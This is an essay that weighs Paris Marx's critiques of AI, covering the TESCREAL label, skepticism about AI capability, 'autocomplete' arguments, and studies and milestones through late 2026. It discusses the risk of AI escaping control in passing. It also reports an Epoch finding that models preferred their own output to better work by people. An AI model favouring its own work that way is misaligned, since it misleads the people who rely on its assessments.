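James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, object from the left in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They share some of the critics' distrust of Silicon Valley's elites, but argue that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing that the label hides. For example, a socialist who wants public hospitals to offer everyone longer lives is a kind of transhumanist, but has very little in common with Peter Thiel. They worry that condemning the whole bundle discourages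 the left from thinking about future technology at all, and they returned to this argument in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). They are criticizing the people who coined the term "TESCREAL", not Marx.

Calling the TESCREAL idea a conspiracy theory goes too far. Gebru and Torres name the people and organizations they mean, and they say that not everyone who works on AGI shares these beliefs. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog has a sharper objection to one of their criteria, arguing in *Against TESCREALISM* that if influence in the AI industry qualifies an ideology for the bundle, then support for the Democratic Party should be in it too.

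### A worked example

Marx merges the groups even without the acronym in a September 2026 article that told readers to worry about present harms instead of science fiction. He begins with the "prophets of AI doom", says that many of them don't think climate change is much of a threat, and links to an essay by Torres against longtermism. He then says that people in the technology industry think we need to merge with computers, and links to a blog post by Altman. In the next sentence he calls them "these same delusional tech CEOs" and says they want us to fear a robot uprising.

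Different people hold the three views in the passage. Those who fear AI include Coxon, Hubinger and Christiano, whose warnings set off that month's coverage. None of them ran an AI company, and Coxon had just left one.

At most, some longtermists hold the view about climate change. Many rank climate change below AI as a cause of extinction, but Brennan cites the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, a leading longtermist, who puts the chance that it will wipe out humanity at one in a thousand. With eight billion people alive, that amounts to eight million expected deaths, not counting deaths from warming that humanity survives. Ord plainly thinks climate change is a threat. Marx could fairly make a different charge, that longtermists give it too little money and attention.

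Altman wants to merge with computers, as do many transhumanists, but that is almost no evidence about the people giving the warnings. In 2023 Marx himself had placed Altman in the opposite camp. Much of the press used the same division to explain OpenAI's crisis that November, when its board fired Altman and then took him back. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* recounts this version, in which the board members sided with the effective altruists and Altman leaned toward the accelerationists.

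Even if most people who fear AI were longtermists and some longtermists wanted to merge with machines, it wouldn't follow that people who fear AI want to merge with machines. Many nurses belong to unions, and some union members drive trains, but that doesn't mean nurses drive trains.

Marx could answer that he wrote "many", not "all", and that some powerful people do combine these ideas. Musk has compared building AGI to summoning a demon, called longtermism "a close match for my philosophy", and wants to merge humans with AI. The passage describes Musk fairly well, but it wrongly attributes the same combination of ideas to the researchers who raised the alarm.

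### Is the safety community just the rationalists?

Karpf says the worried insiders come from the same rationalist circles, which is a simpler reason to group them together. He extends this to "practically the entire AI safety community", and jokes that rationalism is to Silicon Valley what Scientology is to Hollywood. If he is right, Marx can treat the warnings as the product of one subculture, whatever its members think about climate change or merging with machines.

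He is close to right about the core of the field. Yudkowsky did much to create it, Soares leads the research institute Yudkowsky founded, and the team that runs LessWrong says its main motive is to make powerful AI turn out well.

The claim fits the field's best-known supporters much less well. Hinton and Bengio were well known in AI long before LessWrong existed, and Sanders came to the subject from left-wing politics. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Gebru and Torres count as a longtermist organization, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) reports more than 30,000 signatories, far too many to be one social circle. Some of these people probably did borrow their fears from the rationalists, as Karpf might say, but a computer scientist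 who examines an argument and accepts it has not joined the community that first made it.

Karpf also says that rationalists think so highly of themselves that they want the industry to regulate itself, or at least to write the rules that governments then enforce. This describes several AI executives better than it describes Yudkowsky, whose proposed treaty would let governments bomb data centers. It also conflicts with Torres's account to Marx that longtermists broke with the accelerationists because they decided the state had to regulate AGI, though many longtermists remained libertarian about nearly everything else.

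### Shared history, shared beliefs and shared effects

Much of this argument goes wrong because people use evidence that these groups have a common history, such as the Extropian email list, to claim that they believe the same things today. Today's social democrats and communists also have a common history, in the socialist parties of the nineteenth century, but they don't agree.

Whether the rival groups share beliefs depends on which beliefs are compared. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both treat superintelligence as the central issue of our time, and Marx can reject them both for that, but they disagree on the important question of whether it will kill us. Bristow and colleagues find that the chance of AI escaping control is also one of the main things dividing safety advocates from researchers on present harms. That disagreement is about facts, so knowing who was on which email list won't settle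 it.

The groups could still have the same political effect without agreeing on anything. Gebru and Torres argue that talk of existential risk lets companies present themselves as humanity's protectors while they build unsafe products and gather power. OpenAI is their best example. As Gebru told Marx, it began as a nonprofit that promised to save humanity from dangerous AI, then became one of the companies leading the AI race. Fear of AI helped start OpenAI, regardless of what its founders thought about colonizing space.

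It has also produced people who want the race stopped. Torres, according to Brennan, also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Grouping people by what they want governments to do this year, rather than by what they hope for in the far future, would put Torres near Yudkowsky and far from Andreessen. That grouping would be more useful to Marx, since an enforced pause would remove much of the reason for building the data centers he opposes.

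## The charge of underrating what AI can do

Marx's doubts about AI's abilities affect everything else he says about it, because someone who thinks AI barely works has little reason to fear it or to hope for much from it. He set out these doubts in December 2024, in a reply to Casey Newton's Platformer article *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. Newton had written the article after a conference in Berkeley for engineers, safety researchers and people from government. He thought outside critics of AI had lost touch with the people who build and study it. He wrote that the outsiders believe AI "is fake and sucks", while the insiders believe it is "real and dangerous".

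Newton used "real" to mean that AI is a true innovation that will probably support a large, profitable industry. He pointed to ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and to the quarter of a trillion dollars that technology companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure the next year. He also keeps a file of surprising uses, such as software that detects tuberculosis from a patient's voice. The spending is his weakest evidence because it shows only what the companies expect, and he admits that investors sometimes get a whole industry wrong.

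Newton's main target was Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. Marcus had published examples of OpenAI's older models failing at arithmetic and everyday reasoning, but GPT-4 later got all of them right. Newton said Marcus was staring at the floor of AI's abilities while engineers raised the ceiling. Marcus replied that new models often learn the exact examples he publishes and still miss slight variations. Researchers have since tested this by giving models work they can't have seen before.

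Newton didn't mention Marx, but Marx answered on behalf of the skeptics about a week later in Disconnect. He wrote that the two camps were a false choice, because AI "can both suck and be dangerous". He's right. A face recognition program that picks out the wrong suspect is dangerous because it is bad at its job. But Newton's complaint was that skeptics ignore what AI does well, and Marx answered this only briefly. He said that many of the stories in Newton's file don't show what Newton thinks they do, but he didn't go through them.

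### Products, pace and AGI

Marx makes three claims about AI's abilities in that essay, and each needs different evidence. First, he says that companies exaggerate what their products can do, for ideological and commercial reasons. Second, he sees "little reason to believe" that generative AI will keep improving exponentially forever. He places the current boom in a long series of peaks and troughs since John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" to raise money for a summer study in 1956. Third, he calls AGI "little more than a sci-fi dream" of executives who grew up on such stories. Marcus disagrees about this last claim and expects powerful AI to arrive eventually, though probably by other methods.

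A company can exaggerate a product that is improving fast, and progress could stall next year but still lead to AGI in 2060. So evidence for one of these claims does little to support the other two.

Marx's claim about pace is so cautious that hardly anyone would deny it. Marcus made the same point to Newton when he said that babies double in size every month or two "until they don't". But babies still grow into adults, and AI doesn't have to improve forever to transform work or become dangerous, only for long enough. Marx needs the stronger claim that progress will stop soon, and supported it only with the field's history of booms and busts.

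Marx's later statements are no softer. In the Tech Won't Save Us episode *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology w/ Gita Jackson*, recorded in March 2026, he described an OpenAI study as an admission that chatbots will always make things up. In a September 2026 article, he went further than in his 2024 essay by using the word "never" about the scenarios that safety advocates fear.

Chatbots can become much more accurate even if they never stop making mistakes, and people already rely on accountants and doctors who are sometimes wrong. Errors become more dangerous when users trust a product more than it deserves. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that exaggerated claims have encouraged the use of AI in war and health care, and that people who don't know the technology are more likely to accept its wrong answers. Nurses will check a tool's answers if they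 know it is wrong one time in twenty, but they may not if they have heard that it outperforms doctors. Marx's claim about exaggeration would therefore matter even if the products were fairly good.

### Does "autocomplete" settle anything?

In an essay for Transformer in early 2026, Dan Kagan-Kans accused the left of mistaking a description of how AI works for a measure of what it can do. The description is that chatbots calculate which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next, which the writer Cory Doctorow calls "spicy autocomplete". Kagan-Kans traces the idea to Emily Bender, who wrote a 2021 paper with Gebru and others that compared language models to parrots, on the grounds that they produce words without knowing what the words refer to. Bender holds that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning "in principle". If so, no improvement in its answers could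 count against her view. Kagan-Kans says many people who repeat her view think they are describing what AI can do and don't realize they are taking a side in a philosophical debate.

He replies that predicting words well can require considerable skill. A program that has to predict what follows "347 times 29 equals", and thousands of similar calculations it has never seen, will do best if it learns to multiply. Developers now also train models to give answers people prefer and to work through problems step by step. Kagan-Kans compares the skeptics to people who used to say that carbon dioxide couldn't warm the planet because it makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere. The figure is correct, but it leaves out how the gas absorbs heat. This is a good answer to anyone who says that AI "just" predicts words, but we need tests to find out how capable AI is.

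Kagan-Kans doesn't name Marx, and Marx doesn't use the autocomplete argument in his reply to Newton. He came closest to it in the March podcast, when his guest Gita Jackson, a co-founder of the games and culture site Aftermath, said that someone had written a tiny language model in 43 lines of code and that companies like OpenAI add only scale. Marx replied "Totally" and went on to talk about data centers.

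Other parts of the essay apply better to Marx. Kagan-Kans objects to critics who attribute the money and attention going into AI to a trick, and Marx does think that commercial motives inflate AI's reputation. Kagan-Kans accepts that cryptocurrency damaged the industry's credibility, as Marx often argues, but says that crypto never won comparable interest from people with nothing to gain by promoting it. He also mocks the magazine *n+1* for announcing in fall 2025 that AI's progress was already slowing, a few weeks before three much better models came out, a mistake Marx avoided by not giving a date.

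A company can easily replace its telephone staff with a worse chatbot if it saves more in wages than it loses in customers. This weakens Kagan-Kans's complaint that it is absurd for critics to expect bosses to replace workers with software that can't do the work. Marx told Jackson that something similar happened in the 2010s, when people predicted that AI would destroy jobs, but workers instead got software that managed them and put them under more pressure.

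The charge that the left is waiting for the bubble to burst doesn't fit Marx. He told Jackson that the left has studied generative AI and concluded that it is "like a social cancer". But he also predicted that AI companies, which he said were losing money, would make customers dependent on AI and then raise the price. This could happen with a mediocre product, since office software is hard to replace. It is much more likely with a product that people find useful, so Marx's prediction is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is mostly hype.

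### Is the left winning anyway?

Brian Merchant, a technology journalist and friend of Marx's podcast, replied to Kagan-Kans in his newsletter *Blood in the Machine*. In *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*, he points out that polls show Americans more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, that local coalitions often defeat data centers, and that the public cheered the actors and screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. He gives left-wing and liberal critics much of the credit, though he says AI companies' chief executives helped by telling everyone they planned to automate the world's jobs. He wonders whether people who call the left ignorant really want to change the subject.

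Merchant shows that the left is engaged in the politics of AI, which answers part of Kagan-Kans's charge, but he doesn't show that the left is right about the technology. People can stop a data center even if they are wrong about chatbots. Merchant doesn't seem to hold the extreme view himself. He told the Carnegie Endowment that he wouldn't call AI useless, and that there isn't much dispute over whether it can write code.

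Catherine Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, sides mostly with Kagan-Kans, although she finds Merchant persuasive. Her organization, TechEquity, leads a coalition of more than 40 left-leaning groups that has pushed for AI rules in California. She thinks the left owes its recent gains largely to the industry's bad behavior, and that it talks too much about "algorithmic bias" and too little about children, relationships and what it means to be human. She would probably have liked the end of Marx's conversation with Jackson, in which he joked that the tech industry had found religion in building an AGI god, while the left had found it in the soul. She also thinks a movement can't tell the public a convincing story about a technology it has already called unimportant.

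Bracy also argues that it makes no political difference whether AGI is close, because AI is already changing society. This supports Marx's argument about power, but AGI's timing does matter for some policies. Unions can bargain over how employers use AI if it makes jobs worse, but they will have very little to bargain with if it replaces most workers. The left will then need a plan for who owns the machines and how everyone else gets an income. Villarreal (2026), in *Marxism in the Age of AI*, argues for preparing. He agrees with Paris Marx that there is a bubble and that nobody should take the companies at their word, but he thinks AI is on course for AGI, which he expects to begin a new phase of class struggle.

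### The benefits that critics might delay

Supporters of AI think that skeptics are wrong about its benefits as well as its dangers. Andreessen (2023) makes the boldest case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He argues that growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can sustain it forever. He considers AI the most promising technology because he sees it as a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from causes as different as car crashes and pandemics. He concludes that slowing AI down will cost lives, and he calls the deaths that an unbuilt AI would have prevented "a form of murder".

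Marx answered in *The religion of techno-optimism*, an essay for Disconnect. He noted that many of the manifesto's sentences begin with "We believe" and concluded that Andreessen was asking for faith in billionaires. Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, counted at least 113 uses of the phrase and also read the text as a creed. Marx draws on the historian David Noble, who argued in 1997 that the hope of salvation through technology diverts attention from more urgent concerns and makes criticism seem irrelevant.

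This describes the manifesto's tone well, but a person can hold a true belief with religious fervor. Marx's better argument is about the industry's record. Technology companies promised in the 2010s that AI and robots would transform work, but productivity then grew at its lowest rate in decades. Andreessen's whole case for growth depends on rising productivity. Still, disappointing apps from the 2010s are only weak evidence about what AI will do in 2030.

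Andreessen's claim about murder fails because he counts only the deaths caused by delay. A regulator who delays a good drug may cause deaths, but so may one who approves a bad drug, which is why we test drugs before selling them. He also treats AI as a single thing, although a rule that kept a chatbot away from teenagers wouldn't hold up a test for tuberculosis. Spending on AI can also delay a cure. Jackson complained to Marx that a herpes vaccine had lost its funding while the economy was organizing around a few AI companies.

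But part of Andreessen's argument still holds. If AI speeds up medical research, stopping the data centers it runs on would lead to deaths that faster research could have prevented, and Marx would have to weigh those deaths against the harms he wants to avoid. The number of deaths would depend on what AI can do.

### What AI could do by late 2026

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, calls it the most famous problem in mathematics. Volunteers who maintain Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, confirmed the proof. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035.

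The result damages Marx's claim about products. Companies may still exaggerate, but their product helped do something mathematicians had failed to do for more than 160 years. The result also makes the "autocomplete" label useless for predicting what AI can't do. It does less damage to his claim about AGI. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. But Lean immediately checks each step, and most work, such as teaching pupils well, can't be checked by running a program.

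Progress has also been much faster than a reader of Marx's 2024 essay would have expected. Programmers noticed a sudden change at the end of 2025. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, describes giving up writing code by hand after almost four decades and leaving it to AI. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, on tasks from OpenAI's own research that would take a person two to four hours, its agents' completion rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. Seven months of gains don't refute Marx's claim that exponential improvement can't last forever, but they count heavily against the idea that progress had already run out.

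A test by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, is more favorable to Marx. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two of the best models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, score about the same on Epoch's index of standard tests, but OpenAI's scored 17 points lower on these tasks.

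That gap supports an easily defended version of Marx's claim about products. A customer comparing the two models' scores on standard tests would have expected no difference. But two of Anthropic's models matched a paid contractor at analyzing a data center, so the results don't show that the software fails at everything.

The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads didn't rise to match (described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). If AI were the universal problem solver Andreessen describes, it should have raised output more. The result resembles the disappointing productivity figures that Marx cited against him.

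However, a gap like this can appear even when the AI works very well, because the other work needed to release a program limits the gain. Suppose writing code takes a third of the time needed for a release, and deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval take the rest. A rise of 180 percent means programmers write code 2.8 times as fast, which cuts the coding from 33 percent of the original time to about 12. The other 67 percent doesn't change, so the whole job takes about 79 percent as long as before, and the company can release about 27 percent more programs.

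Marcus's main argument is now financial. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) still calls language models unreliable. He allows that they may be improving, but argues that they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions that investors are putting in. Newton defined "real" AI as something that could support a profitable industry, and Marcus says that profits remain elusive, so by Newton's own definition the argument from 2024 isn't over. But the companies could go bankrupt even if the technology works, just as railway investors lost fortunes in the nineteenth century while the trains kept running.

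Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer a way to reconcile these results in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will be limited by how slowly people and organizations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers can be checked and its performance on open-ended ones. The Riemann proof is a checkable task, while much of Epoch's research work is open-ended.

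Kapoor and Narayanan have long been critics of AI hype. In 2025 they described AI as a "normal" technology like electricity, and said this was "not to understate its impact" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). Narayanan calls himself a techno-optimist, but he told the digital rights group EFF that he doesn't share Andreessen's confidence that things will work out if companies do as they like. He thinks someone has to consider what could go wrong.

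Marx could accept most of this without giving up his politics. If institutions decide how AI affects people, then it matters a great deal who controls those institutions, as he has argued all along. But he would have to drop the suggestion that AI's abilities are mostly a sales pitch. He would also have to reconsider "never", because Kapoor and his colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume this would lead to superintelligence.
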